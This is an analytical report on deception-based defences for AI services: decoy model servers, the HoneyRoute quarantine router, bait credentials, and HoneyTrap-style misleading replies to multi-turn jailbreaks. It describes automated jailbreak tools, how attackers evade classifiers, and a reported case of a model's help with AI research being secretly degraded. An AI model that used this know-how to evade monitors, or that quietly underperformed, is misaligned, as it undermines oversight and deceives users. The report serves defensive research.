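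Requests for missing models don't prove resale, since GreyNoise's visitors also requested many models by name to see which would respond. The coding session is stronger evidence because a scanner wouldn't need to send a developer's directories, but the user could have found the server and connected to it knowingly. A copy of the listing that led the user there would confirm resale.

Elzer and colleagues may have recorded another sign of resale in the same summer. Their decoys received 172 system prompts (standing instructions to the model), all telling the model to pretend to be a more capable one, either Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2. They class these prompts as role-playing attacks. But someone selling access to a cheap model under a better model's name would need the same instruction, in case a customer asked the model what it was. Elzer and colleagues do not consider this explanation, and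 the prompts alone cannot confirm it.

Security Arsenal also describes middlemen who forward customers' requests to whatever servers they have found, in which case the address in the decoy's log belongs to the middleman and the files belong to the customer. Zenity recorded a group running five sub-agents that had used up its credits with a paid provider. Error logs showed that the group's routing software used the decoy as a fallback. Zenity counts the group among its threat actors, but a group that had paid for a routing service might not know which servers it used. Another visitor's session exposed a development environment, a project's change history and scripts for finding targets. The scripts make hostile intent more plausible in that case.

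Many developers rely on such intermediaries. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million downloads of New API, a popular template for building a router. It also cites a study of 428 routers by Liu and colleagues, in which nine inserted malicious tool calls and 18 misused credentials passing through them. Users have no easy way to tell which routers do this. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* explains that an agent cannot tell from the outside whether a router has returned the provider's answer or a substitute.

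This weakens the usual argument that a decoy's log contains only hostile traffic because nobody has a legitimate reason to contact it. The argument holds for a server that only scanners can find, but once someone advertises the server as a free model, honest people have a reason to send it their work. Zenity's overview treats every interaction as coming from a real attacker, which is no longer a safe assumption. An operator should therefore look for hostile actions in the trace before publishing a visitor's address or asking others to block it.

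### Keeping less of what arrives

Wiz's missing prompts were a reason to record every request in full, but the SANS session is a reason to keep those records only briefly. An operator can encrypt the complete requests, limit access to a few people, extract what the study needs within a few days, and then delete the originals. Before anyone reads the text, software can search for passwords and keys and replace each with a fingerprint, a code that shows whether the same secret appears again without revealing it. Such software misses secrets in unusual formats, so a person still has to check anything intended for publication.

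The parts of a request need different treatment. One reasonable division would be:

| Part of the request | Whose information it may contain | What to keep after analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instructions and tool definitions | The software's makers and sometimes the user | The text, after a check for names and keys |
| Conversation and file output | The user, an employer and its customers | A short description of the task |
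| Passwords and keys | The owners of the accounts | The type of key and its fingerprint |
| Names, handles and project history | The user and colleagues | Nothing, once any necessary notification is complete |
| Network address | The user or a middleman | A pseudonym |

Elzer and colleagues released a dataset of all the requests they captured, with source addresses replaced by pseudonyms. They don't describe any similar change to the text of the requests. Replacing the addresses was probably enough for most of their data, since the typical prompt was a trivial test, but it would not be enough for a coding session, where a directory path can contain the user's name and the conversation can describe an employer's unreleased product.

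Operators also need a plan for notifying people whose information they have received. If a log contains a key, the operator can ask the issuing company to cancel it. Testing the key first would mean using someone else's account. A GitHub handle or an email address may allow direct contact, but its owner could be the attacker, as Zenity Labs suspects in the Codex case. A warning would then reveal the decoy. Notifying the company that issued the key avoids this problem.

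The operator may be unable to identify a user who arrives through a middleman, but can still refuse further requests from that session. The operator can use the error message to tell the user that the server is not the advertised service and that they should replace any keys the agent has seen. This may expose the decoy, but it gives the user a chance to stop sending files to someone they don't know.

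### Data protection and interception law

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a network address can be personal data. Replacing the address with a pseudonym does not change this for an operator who can reverse the replacement. The General Data Protection Regulation recognises network security as a legitimate interest that can justify processing such data, unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh it. The operator may collect only what the purpose requires and keep it in identifiable form only as long as necessary. These rules make it hard to justify keeping complete coding sessions indefinitely.

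The regulation also gives people a right to know who holds their data. If an operator obtains data about someone from another source, such as the names of colleagues in a developer's project history, it generally has to inform them within a month. This doesn't apply if informing them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An operator with only a first name from a file path could probably use this exception, but one with a list of work email addresses would find this harder.

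Interception law depends largely on who takes part in the communication. The US federal Wiretap Act generally allows a party to record an electronic communication, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. A decoy's operator can plausibly claim to be a party when the decoy answers requests itself. The claim is weaker if the decoy forwards requests to a real provider and copies an exchange between two others. Some states also require every party's consent. The Wiretap Act's separate exception for monitoring intruders covers people acting under government authority, so a private company cannot simply rely on it.

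The SANS session is a difficult case under these rules, because the user probably meant it for a different service and did not know who was recording it.

### No commands on a stranger's machine

The decoy operator's strictest duty is never to return a tool call. Some users let their agents run tools without confirmation, so a tool call from the decoy would run on their machines with their privileges. Even a harmless command, such as one that reads the machine's name, would give the operator unauthorised access, which is a crime in both the United States and the United Kingdom. Neither country has a general exception for private defenders. According to OffSeq, the SANS decoy did not trigger any tools.

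Forbidding tool calls is not enough, however, because a decoy can run code on a visitor's machine in other ways. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes laboratory tests in which the security firm NebuSec built seven decoys aimed at ARTEX, the attack framework that Roh and colleagues also studied. Six of them ran NebuSec's code inside ARTEX's own container in 33 of 36 runs, and the seventh did so in all eight of its runs. None of the working decoys used prompt injection. The duty should therefore cover anything an operator designs to run on a visitor's machine.

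NebuSec ran its tests only in a laboratory. On the open internet, the same traps could run code on a hired tester's machine, since ARTEX is open-source software with legitimate uses. Attackers also work from hijacked computers, so the code could run on another victim's machine.

### Whether a real model should answer

A decoy with a real model could show how an agent responds to failure, which targets it moves to and what it does with stolen data. It would also be more convincing when visitors test it, although a decoy can pass simple tests without a model. About 60% of the requests that Elzer and colleagues received at their main prompt endpoint were arithmetic questions, most of which a short script can answer.

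The main objection is that useful answers would help a real attack, however tightly the decoy's outbound traffic is restricted. A capable model could have helped the Strix visitor plan an attack on the auction site at the decoy operator's expense. The visitor would also gain anonymity. Infosecurity Magazine explains that attackers who use a stranger's model avoid the account bans that providers impose for abuse.

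A single decoy adds little to the total supply of free computing. Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed Ollama servers, so an attacker who gets nothing from one can try another. But the decoy could still help someone attack a site, and its operator would be supplying the model knowingly, unlike someone who left a server exposed by mistake. Using a weaker model and limiting the length of replies would reduce the help without eliminating it.

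The duty not to return tool calls further weakens the case for a real model. A capable model will try to use any tools it is given, so the operator would have to remove every tool call from its replies. Without tool calls, an agent cannot scan a network or open a file, and its user will soon notice that nothing is happening. The operator would therefore bear the cost and risk of a real model without seeing the later stages of the attack, which were the main reason to provide one.

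Decoys can collect a lot of information without that risk. Symantec captured its agent's full instructions even though its decoy executed none of the attacker's tools. The SANS decoy received the history of a session because the client sent it automatically. Elzer and colleagues left out a model to save money and to protect the host machine from compromise, though they suggest that future versions could use a small one. They saw nobody use their decoys to attack third parties, but this does not show that such attacks are rare, because a decoy without a model would be no use for directing one.

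Researchers who want to see the later stages can run the captured instructions in an isolated laboratory, with a real model and a fake target that they own. The agent can then use its tools without touching anyone else's machine. The laboratory cannot reproduce the decisions of anyone who was steering the original agent.

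## HoneyRoute and the diversion of suspicious requests to a separate model

In a September 2026 preprint, Jin, an independent researcher, described HoneyRoute, a router that diverts suspicious requests to a quarantine model. Almost all the attacks in the tests came from datasets and scripts, so there is no evidence yet of what real attackers do after they are diverted.

### How the router scores a request

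The router first uses a language model with 0.8 billion parameters to turn each request into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers representing the text. This model is frozen, so training never changes it. Seven small classifiers, called heads, then take the embedding as input. Each has about 70,000 parameters and gives a score between 0 and 1 for one type of attack.

Each type of attack has its own threshold. The router divides each score by its threshold, and if the largest ratio, called the margin, is 1 or more, it sends the request to the decoy. Suppose the threshold for malicious code is 0.5. A score of 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.2, so the router diverts the request. A score of 0.45 gives a ratio of 0.9, so the router sends the request to the production model unless the score for another type of attack reaches its threshold.

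To cover a new type of attack, the operator trains one more head, which takes minutes and leaves the others unchanged. The frozen model belongs to a family that Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, built to detect attacks on AI agents. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes the family. In Ant Group's tests, increasing the number of heads from five to 50,000 added only 9 milliseconds per request. Finding good training examples for a new head is probably harder than running it.

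The seven types follow Ant Group's categories. Five cover requests, such as jailbreaks or attempts to steal information. The other two cover a model's answers, such as a leaked key, but no answer exists yet when the router decides where to send a request. Jin's detection test still includes examples of such answers, so part of the score is based on text that the router would not normally see.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

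Ant Group's categories leave out attacks that become visible only over several turns. An attacker can start with innocent questions and approach the harmful one gradually, so that no single message looks suspicious enough to divert. HoneyRoute therefore has a session tracker that records the margins of earlier turns.

Adding up the margins didn't work. Jin had a language model, GLM-5.3, write 14 attacks of this kind and 30 harmless conversations, and the running total flagged 97% of the harmless ones. Even the ordinary rule for single messages flagged 73% of them. Harmless messages typically had margins just below 1, so over several turns at least one usually crossed the threshold.

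The change in the margins over a conversation was more useful. The average margin rose from 0.94 on the first turn to 1.51 on the fifth in the attacks, but stayed almost flat in the harmless conversations. A rule that required a rise of at least 0.05 per turn and a final margin of at least 1.1 caught all 14 attacks and flagged two of the 30 harmless conversations. This result overstates the rule's accuracy because the limits were set using the same conversations. In a second test, which used separate conversations to set the limits, the tracker caught all 35 attacks and flagged two of 25 harmless conversations.

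A language model wrote these conversations too, and the attackers it wrote may escalate more steadily than people do. Jin also tried four attack sequences written by people, but the first message of each was enough to trigger the router, so they did not test the tracker.

### Detection results

The main detection test had 103 examples, 61 of them attacks. The router caught 56 of the attacks (91.8%) and took a median of 38 milliseconds. Jin reports a precision of 90.3% (the share of flagged examples that were attacks), which means the router also flagged six of the 42 harmless examples.

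The preprint's abstract also reports that the router caught 95% of attacks (95% recall) with no false alarms. This result cannot come from the same set of scores as the six false alarms, because catching more attacks requires a lower threshold, and lowering the threshold cannot remove false alarms. The figure may come from testing each type of attack separately.

Jin stresses that the router was 385 times faster than a two-stage system that passed uncertain requests to a larger guard model. But that guard model took 14.8 seconds per request, which is far too slow for a live service. Llama Guard 4, a public moderation model, is a fairer comparison. It took 68 milliseconds on the same examples, caught 54 attacks and flagged no harmless requests. HoneyRoute's router needs much less hardware and scores each type of attack separately, but it is not clearly the better detector.

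The counts for a larger test do not add up. Jin describes a set of 1,103 examples, then lists 600 attacks made from existing ones, 496 public jailbreak prompts and 520 harmless requests, a total of 1,616. The reported error rates suggest that the 600 attacks included the public prompts, but that would still make 1,120 examples. On this set the router caught 98% of the attacks with a precision of 82%, so it must have flagged roughly 129 harmless requests, about a quarter of them. Of these false alarms, 43 were technical questions in Chinese.

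A simulated attacker who could see the router's score rewrote each of 40 attacks over four rounds to evade the router, and only one got through. Jin did not test attackers who have a copy of the router's model or who work out its threshold by sending many requests.

### Two decoys and the trade-off between them

HoneyRoute has two kinds of quarantine model. The first is just a script that picks from a library of prepared replies, imitates the service's error messages and can plant fake credentials. It costs almost nothing to run. The second, a replica, is from the same model family as the production model and receives prompts in the same format. Jin suggests using the script against floods of requests, and the replica against jailbreaks and model extraction.

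A good decoy has to be convincing and reveal something about the attacker. Jin calls the first property fidelity and measures it as the share of harmless requests for which the decoy's answer means the same as the production model's. The second property is traceability, the amount of information in each interaction that could help recognise the attacker later. A fake key in an answer increases traceability, because the attacker may try to use it from another account, but it lowers fidelity by making the answer different from the production model's.

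To measure the trade-off, Jin sent 300 harmless requests to each version of the decoy and had GLM-5.3 compare the answers with the production model's.

| Version | Answers judged equivalent | Fidelity | What it records about attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica without bait | 264 of 284 | 92.9% | The full session |
| Bait in every answer | 19 of 249 | 7.6% | A planted credential every time |
| Selective bait | 224 of 252 | 88.9% | A planted credential for 25 of 30 attack prompts |

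The totals are below 300 because the judge did not reach a usable verdict on every pair. Selective bait appears only when a request scores at least 0.7 or seems designed to identify the model, for example by asking it to repeat a random string. The decoy also puts the fake credential in a natural sentence instead of a note at the end.

The 7.6% figure is unreliable, because it rose to about 80% when Jin swapped the order in which the judge saw the two answers. The selective version's score fell only from 89% to 85%, and a judge from another developer gave the replica the same 93%. Bait in every answer probably does make a decoy less convincing, but nobody can tell from this test by how much. The script's library of prepared replies has no fidelity score, because the test of constant bait used the replica's answers with a fake credential added.

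Selective bait also put fake credentials in the answers to 116 of the 300 harmless requests. The judge rejected or could not assess too few answers to account for all of these, so it must have passed at least 40 answers with a fake credential as equivalent. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet and receives an unexplained password would probably notice. The fidelity score therefore does not measure whether a person would become suspicious.

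The replica gets the maximum traceability score only because the operator records every session, so a production model with complete logging would score the same.

### What the fidelity test leaves out

Jin measured fidelity only on harmless requests, but an attacker would be more likely to compare how the two models handle a request that the production model refuses. If the replica refused less often, the attacker could notice the difference and might receive real help. If it refused as often, the defender would learn little beyond what a log of the production model would show.

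The models also have too much in common, since the router, the production model and the replica all belong to the SingGuard family. The production model's download page, inclusionAI's *SingGuard 8b*, describes it as a model that judges content against safety rules, so in the test one moderation model stood in for a company's assistant and a related one imitated it. A company with a large general-purpose assistant may not have a smaller related model that answers so similarly. The replica would also have no access to tools or customers' data, so it could not answer a question about someone's order.

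Jin lists model extraction among the threats but did not test it. A faithful replica would defend poorly against it, because an attacker who trained a model on the replica's answers would get almost the copy they wanted. To spoil the copy, the decoy would have to give answers that are wrong in ways the attacker does not notice.

The preprint tests whether the recorded sessions help identify a returning attacker. Jin simulated 30 campaigns that varied the wording and apparent identity of their requests. Given one request, the system picked the right campaign 56.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance. In a separate test with 150 campaigns, it was right 25% of the time. When the system had to decide whether two requests belonged together, only about 10% of the links it made were correct. A match might give an analyst a useful lead, but it is much too weak a basis for closing an account.

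### When diversion saves money

The preprint describes a stress test with 250 requests, of which 150 imitated a flood, mostly with very long prompts, and 100 were harmless requests from the production log. The router diverted all 150 flood requests. The production model's token use (tokens are the short pieces of text a model processes) fell 97.8%, from 708,077 to 15,351. The median time for harmless requests rose from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds.

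Most of that work moved to a second model, unless the scripted decoy handled it. Blocking the flood of requests would have saved the production model just as many tokens without running a second model.

Jin also gives a condition for when diversion is cheaper than sending everything to the production model. Every request pays for the router, but only the diverted share saves anything, so the gateway cost has to be spread over that share:

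decoy cost + (gateway cost ÷ diverted share) < production cost

Suppose a request costs 1 on the production model and 0.4 on the decoy, and the gateway adds 0.01 to every request. If the router diverts 2% of requests, the decoy and gateway together cost 0.4 + 0.01/0.02 = 0.9 per diverted request, which is less than 1, so diversion saves money. At 1% they cost 0.4 + 0.01/0.01 = 1.4, and diversion loses money. The break-even point is about 1.7%. The amounts are small either way, since diverting 2% of requests lowers the total bill by 0.2%.

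In Jin's set-up, the replica has 9 billion parameters and the production model has 8 billion, so the replica is unlikely to cost less for the same request. If the two cost the same, the condition cannot hold. The replica took less than half as long per request in the stress test, but only because its requests were shorter, according to the preprint.

The formula also counts every diverted request as a saving, including those from honest users. In this example, a service with 1% malicious traffic would lose money with a perfect router, but a router that wrongly diverted another 7% of traffic would appear to pay for itself. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to run a quarantine model, and the operator has to want the traces enough to pay for them.

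### Honest users among the diverted requests

In the stress test, the router also diverted seven of the 100 harmless requests. If a live service received 100,000 requests and 1% were malicious, a router with 91.8% recall would divert 918 of the 1,000 malicious requests. At the same 7% error rate, it would also divert 6,930 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only about 12% of the 7,848 diverted requests would be attacks. For half of them to be attacks, the router would have to divert fewer than one harmless request in 100.

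The share of diverted requests that are attacks depends heavily on how much of the traffic is malicious. A language model labelled 65 of the 710 requests (about 9%) in Jin's production log as something other than harmless, and at that rate 57% of the diverted requests would be attacks. But it is unclear whether the log is representative. A smaller set from another day had one attack in 44 requests.

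The 7% is also the lowest error rate in any of the tests that used the router's original settings.

| Test | Harmless examples | Flagged or diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test | 100 requests | 7 |
| Main detection test | 42 | 6 |
| Larger detection test | About 520 | About 129 |
| Questions about defensive security | 30 | 9 |
| Invented conversations | 30 conversations | 22 |

The bait test scores are also worrying, because more than 22% of the 300 harmless requests scored above 0.7. If the scores are on the same scale as the router's default threshold of 0.5, the router would have diverted at least that many. The preprint does not explain why the stress test, which used requests from the same log, produced so few false alarms.

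If the decoy is a replica, the 6,930 honest requests in the example would most likely get answers much like the usual ones. At the measured fidelity, though, around 490 would get an answer with a different meaning. Some would get a fake credential. All 6,930 would be recorded in a log of suspected attackers, and the operator might use them to build attacker profiles. These false alarms are hard to reconcile with Jin's claim, in the ethics statement, that HoneyRoute changes nothing visible for harmless clients.

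Counts from the larger detection test suggest that a second check before diversion would greatly increase the share of diverted requests that are attacks. The router missed 12 of the 600 attacks and Llama Guard 4 missed 47, including eight that the router also missed. If the router diverted a request only when both flagged it, 51 attacks would get through, so recall would be 91.5%. Llama Guard 4 flagged only about 19 harmless requests, so the combination would flag at most that many. With 1% malicious traffic, at least 20% of diverted requests would then be attacks, compared with about 4% for the router alone on the same set.

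Anthropic uses a two-stage check of this kind on a live service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads the production model's internal signals and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. During December 2025, the small classifier passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system looks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower task than HoneyRoute's. Still, its first stage treated exchanges as suspicious about as readily as HoneyRoute's router, and Anthropic used that result only to trigger a second check.

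Another option is to wait for better evidence before diverting a request, such as contact with a planted lure, one of the triggers Roh and colleagues used. An ordinary question about security would not set off this trigger.

### Retraining the router on its own traces

HoneyRoute is supposed to improve as it runs. The operator extracts the technique, the apparent goal and a behavioural profile from each diverted session and uses them as labels to train the next version of the heads. An automatic test blocks any new version that performs worse than set limits.

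Jin ran three daily versions from 1 to 3 September 2026, replacing one head each day. Accuracy stayed exactly the same, so the test showed neither harm nor benefit from the updates.

The improvement that the preprint does report came from an extra head trained to reduce false alarms. The router had diverted nine of 30 harmless questions about defensive security, such as how to strengthen a firewall. Jin trained the head on 37 new questions of this kind and 40 attack examples, and let it overrule the router when a score was between 0.5 and 0.8. On the 30 test questions, false alarms fell from nine (30%) to one (3.3%). With so few questions, the true rate could still be as high as 17%.

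None of the 37 questions came from diverted sessions, and the preprint describes the exercise as a simulation of the loop. The exercise therefore shows that a small correction can work, but not that traces can supply one.

Traces alone would probably not be enough, because the decoy receives only requests that the router has flagged as suspicious, so its log contains none of the attacks the router missed. The log also contains the router's false alarms. If the operator labels everything in it as an attack, the next version of the router will learn to repeat those mistakes with more confidence. Someone has to review samples of both the diverted requests and those that reached the production model. An attacker who knows the log is used for training could also try to add misleading examples to it.

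### Fallback routing at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic already send some flagged requests to a different model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors look for suspicious cybersecurity activity in requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such work. The request logs and a notice in the product show the user which model answered. People who do legitimate security work can verify their identity to keep access to the stronger model.

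Anthropic also diverts suspicious requests to a separate model in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check every request for topics such as offensive hacking and dual-use biology, as well as attempts at model extraction. A flagged request goes to one of the company's Opus models, with a notice and a label on the answer. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a switch.

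Both companies switch models as a safety measure, to keep their most capable models from helping with an attack while still giving most people a useful answer. The fallback models are ordinary products, with no fake answers or planted credentials, and neither company presents the switch as a way to study attackers. Anthropic does keep data that could be used to study them. It introduced a 30-day retention period for all Fable 5 traffic, and TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that the company uses the data to refine its classifiers but not to train models. This resembles HoneyRoute's loop, except that the records cover all users and so include attacks that the classifiers missed.

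False alarms have been a problem here too. In a personal blog post, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) counts dozens of complaints from programmers about wrongly redirected requests, and adds that repeated flags can lead OpenAI to redirect everything from an account. Anthropic estimates that Fable 5 switches models in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic admits that it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch, knowing that this would frustrate honest users. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

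Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow the classifiers. It can do this because users know when a switch has happened. Users whom HoneyRoute diverts by mistake would have no reason to complain, so the operator would lose the easiest way to find these errors.

The closest known case to a hidden diversion also involves Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic secretly limited the model's help with developing advanced language models. According to the original description, quoted by Willison (2026), the same model still answered, but Anthropic made it less effective, for instance by modifying the prompt. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After strong criticism, Anthropic apologised within days and replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

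*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding its limits, which was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. An operator of HoneyRoute would have the same reason for secrecy and a stronger one, since a decoy is useless if attackers know it is a decoy. But in the example with 1% malicious traffic, HoneyRoute would secretly redirect nearly 8% of all requests, more than 200 times the share that Anthropic expected its hidden limits to affect.

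## HoneyTrap and decoy answers to multi-turn jailbreaks

HoneyRoute moves a suspected attacker to a separate model. Two other designs, HoneyTrap and the Active Honeypot Guardrail, keep the attacker in the same conversation and change what the replies contain. Both target multi-turn jailbreaks, the gradual attacks that HoneyRoute's session tracker is meant to catch.

### Why a refusal helps the attacker

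An attacker who gets a refusal knows that the last wording failed and can try another. Automated tools such as PAIR do this at scale. In PAIR, one language model writes a prompt, a second model (the judge) scores the target's reply, and the first model uses the score to rewrite the prompt. Refusals tend to use familiar phrases, so the judge can easily identify them without a person reading the failed attempts.

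Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, describe this mathematically. They work for Keysight, a company that sells security products. In their worst case, every prompt would produce a harmful reply if the defence did not catch it. Let m be the share of harmful replies that the defence misses, and j the share of those that the attacker's judge recognises as successes. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

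1 − (1 − m × j)^N

Suppose the defence misses 5% of attacks and the judge recognises 90% of successes. Each attempt then has a 4.5% chance of producing a recognised success, and 50 attempts have a 90% chance of producing at least one. In this formula the attacker learns nothing between attempts, so refusals help the attacker only by making failures easy to discard.

Evidence that attackers also learn from refusals is weaker. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, ran PAIR against a filter. Of the attacks that eventually succeeded, 12% had done so by the first step, 36% by the third and 100% by the fifth. But an attacker who rephrased at random would also succeed more often over time. Comparing PAIR with a tool that never sees the replies would show how much the refusals help the attacker.

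Both teams replace the refusal with a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak. If the judge wrongly accepts a share g of these decoy replies, and the attacker checks only one candidate by hand, the chance of success stays below:

m × j ÷ (m × j + g × (1 − m))

With the same figures and g at 70%, the limit is about 6%, however many attempts the attacker makes. Soosahabi and Namsani tested six judges, which accepted between 43% and 98% of decoy replies. They then ran three automated attack tools against two models, with 50 harmful goals for each tool. The attacks produced harmful content 6% to 20% of the time with ordinary blocking and 0% to 2% of the time with decoy replies. One of the tools, PAIR, stopped early in 90 of its 100 runs because it wrongly classified a decoy reply as a success.

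Multi-turn attacks are harder to stop with decoy replies. Zhao and colleagues tested X-Teaming, an automated tool that attacks over a whole conversation, on GPT-4.1-mini with four sets of harmful requests. The attacks succeeded in 77% to 98% of cases without extra protection and in 13% to 55% with decoy replies. An output filter alone did better (8% to 26%), and combining the two reduced the rate to 2% or less.

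### HoneyTrap's four agents

To refuse a request, the defender has to decide what the user wants, and a single message may not be enough to tell. In *HoneyTrap*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example that begins with a question about holding politicians accountable and leads towards a defamatory article about a US president. Over three turns, HoneyTrap's estimate of the probability that the user was malicious rose from 9% to 34% to 55%. A system that blocked the first message would also block many people with an ordinary interest in politics.

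HoneyTrap therefore increases the deception as the evidence grows. It consists of four agents, each a language model with instructions for its role:

- The Threat Interceptor delays the reply and keeps it vague.
- The Misdirection Controller writes evasive replies that look useful. They are long and full of technical terms, so the attacker thinks the jailbreak has almost worked, but they contain nothing the attacker can use.
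- The Forensic Tracker records each message, labels the attacker's apparent strategy and writes a report on how the attack developed.
- The System Harmonizer reviews the other agents' replies and adjusts the deception.

All the agents also have instructions to answer harmless questions directly. Their work takes a total of 1.2 to 1.5 seconds per interaction, which Li and colleagues describe as a deliberate burden on the attacker. That delay would hardly matter to an automated tool.

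The researchers built a test set of 100 attack conversations and 100 harmless ones, each three to ten turns long. The attacks use seven strategies, such as role play, gradual changes of topic and arguments from false premises. Li and colleagues report three measures:

- The attack success rate is the share of conversations with at least one reply that a judge model rates 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of harmfulness.
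- The mislead success rate is the share with at least one reply rated exactly 2, which they define as misleading.
- Attack resource consumption is the average number of tokens used in a conversation.

The HoneyTrap paper compares its system with four defences that only add instructions to the prompt: PAT, RPO, GoalPriority and Self-Reminder. The table adds up the paper's results for the seven strategies and shows the best of the four defences in each case.

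| Model | Successful attacks out of 100: HoneyTrap | Best other defence | "Misled" conversations out of 100: HoneyTrap | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 9 | 53 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 8 | 59 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 23 | 54 | 28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 25 | 67 | 30 |

HoneyTrap clearly produced more replies that the judge considered misleading, but on the two OpenAI models it stopped only two or three more attacks than the best alternative. Li and colleagues report averages that make the difference look larger. For GPT-4, they give attack success rates of 5.7% with HoneyTrap and 11.8% with the best alternative, which don't match their results for the separate strategies. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the success rates may not apply to current models.

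The researchers also tried attacks that put the whole jailbreak into one carefully written prompt. Between 2% and 17% of these succeeded, depending on the model and strategy.

The mislead success rate depends only on the judge's rating of a reply, so it does not measure whether anyone was misled. The same conversation can count as both misled and successful. The token count is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort, since it rises whenever the defender writes longer replies, and the defender pays for those. Li and colleagues give several figures for the increase, including 149% in the abstract, 39% to 62% over the other defences on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and "19.8 times" elsewhere.

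### Bait questions in the Active Honeypot Guardrail

*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) puts more emphasis on finding out what the user wants. The protected model first writes an answer. A response filter then rewrites any part that someone could use to cause harm, removing steps, quantities and similar details but keeping the answer on topic. A second model, a version of Llama 3 8B trained to write bait questions, adds one to the answer. The user sees the filtered answer and the question together.

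The system chooses a question by assigning the request to one of 13 sensitive subjects and one of six stages of activity, such as creating something or distributing it. A question about how an object was invented belongs to the creation stage, while one about reaching an audience belongs to distribution. The bait invites the user to go one step further without giving instructions.

The system treats malicious intent as confirmed once it has gathered enough evidence over several turns. The evidence includes how readily the user follows the bait, how much detail they ask for and whether they use evasive wording. A language model also judges whether the messages contain dangerous information. Wu and colleagues don't say how they weigh these signals or how much evidence is enough, so another team could not reproduce the decision.

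Wu and colleagues tested the guardrail with ActorAttack, an automated multi-turn attack, on requests from a public collection of jailbreaks. The guardrail stopped 98.05% of attacks, compared with 19.96% for GPT-4o's own defences. But the collection contains no harmless requests, so a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. They call their paper a "very simple preprint" and promise larger tests later.

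Wu and colleagues also propose a bait-quality score that combines how attractive the bait is with how dangerous the reply is. The best result on both scales is 0, and the combined score is 0 whenever the result on either scale is 0. A completely safe reply would therefore get a perfect score even if no attacker ever took the bait. They report about 0.08 on each scale but not the combined score.

### An invented conversation about a puzzle box

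Suppose a toy company holds a competition to open a wooden puzzle box, and its assistant must not reveal the solution. A user first asks how puzzle boxes work. The assistant explains sliding panels and hidden magnets, and the defender learns only what the user is interested in.

The user then asks which mechanisms are hardest to find. The assistant gives a general answer and asks whether the user wants to build a box or open one. The user replies that they are writing a story in which a thief opens the competition box, and asks for a realistic description. The defender now knows that the user is interested in this particular box, but the story may be genuine.

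In the third reply, the assistant describes the thief's growing frustration, leaves out the moves, and asks whether the story could use an invented box. The user says no and asks for the exact order of the panels. This is fairly good evidence that the user wants the solution, because the story would work just as well with an invented box. It isn't proof, since some writers care about accuracy.

The two designs would probably differ most at the fourth reply. HoneyTrap's Misdirection Controller might write several paragraphs about "panel alignment" and suggest that the solution is close, while the guardrail would give another general answer and another bait question. The question about an invented box was honest, yet it produced the most useful evidence. The false suggestion of progress in HoneyTrap's reply would show only how long the user keeps trying.

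### Model judges and scripted attackers

Both studies relied mainly on language models to judge whether a reply was useless to an attacker. This is a problem because decoy replies work on models that mistake the appearance of help for real help, and a judge with the same weakness cannot reliably tell whether a reply is harmless. For example, Llama Guard 3, a moderation model, labelled 98% of Soosahabi and Namsani's harmless decoy replies as unsafe. They dealt with this better in their main experiment, where two newer models checked the apparent successes that were not decoy replies and a person settled any disagreements.

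Li and colleagues checked their judge against one other judge model and human reviewers. The reviewers confirmed that HoneyTrap gave more misleading replies, but they found successful attacks in 6% of conversations with HoneyTrap and 5% with Self-Reminder, which reminds the model to behave responsibly. Li and colleagues nevertheless claim that HoneyTrap had the lowest attack success rate with every judge. In another check, harmless conversations scored about 3.85 on average and attacks about 2.03, although higher scores are supposed to mean more harmful replies. The judge may have been rating helpfulness instead, or that check may have used a different scale.

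Neither study reports tests with live human attackers. Li and colleagues wrote their attack conversations in advance, and if the messages stayed fixed, no reply could have changed what the attacker did next. ActorAttack adapts to the replies, but it is a program. A person might notice that a long answer contains nothing useful, or test the supposed instructions and find that they do not work. Soosahabi and Namsani leave experiments with human attackers to future work.

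### Innocent users with sensitive questions

HoneyTrap's harmless conversations came from general collections of writing, mathematics, coding and similar tasks, so they hardly tested what happens when an honest person asks about a sensitive subject. With HoneyTrap running, the four models scored between 7.1 and 8.4 on helpfulness. Li and colleagues say this is comparable to the models' normal performance, but they give no scores without HoneyTrap. They also give a request for an article about a politician's substance abuse as an example of a harmless question, but it closely resembles their main example of an attack, so HoneyTrap could easily treat a journalist as an attacker.

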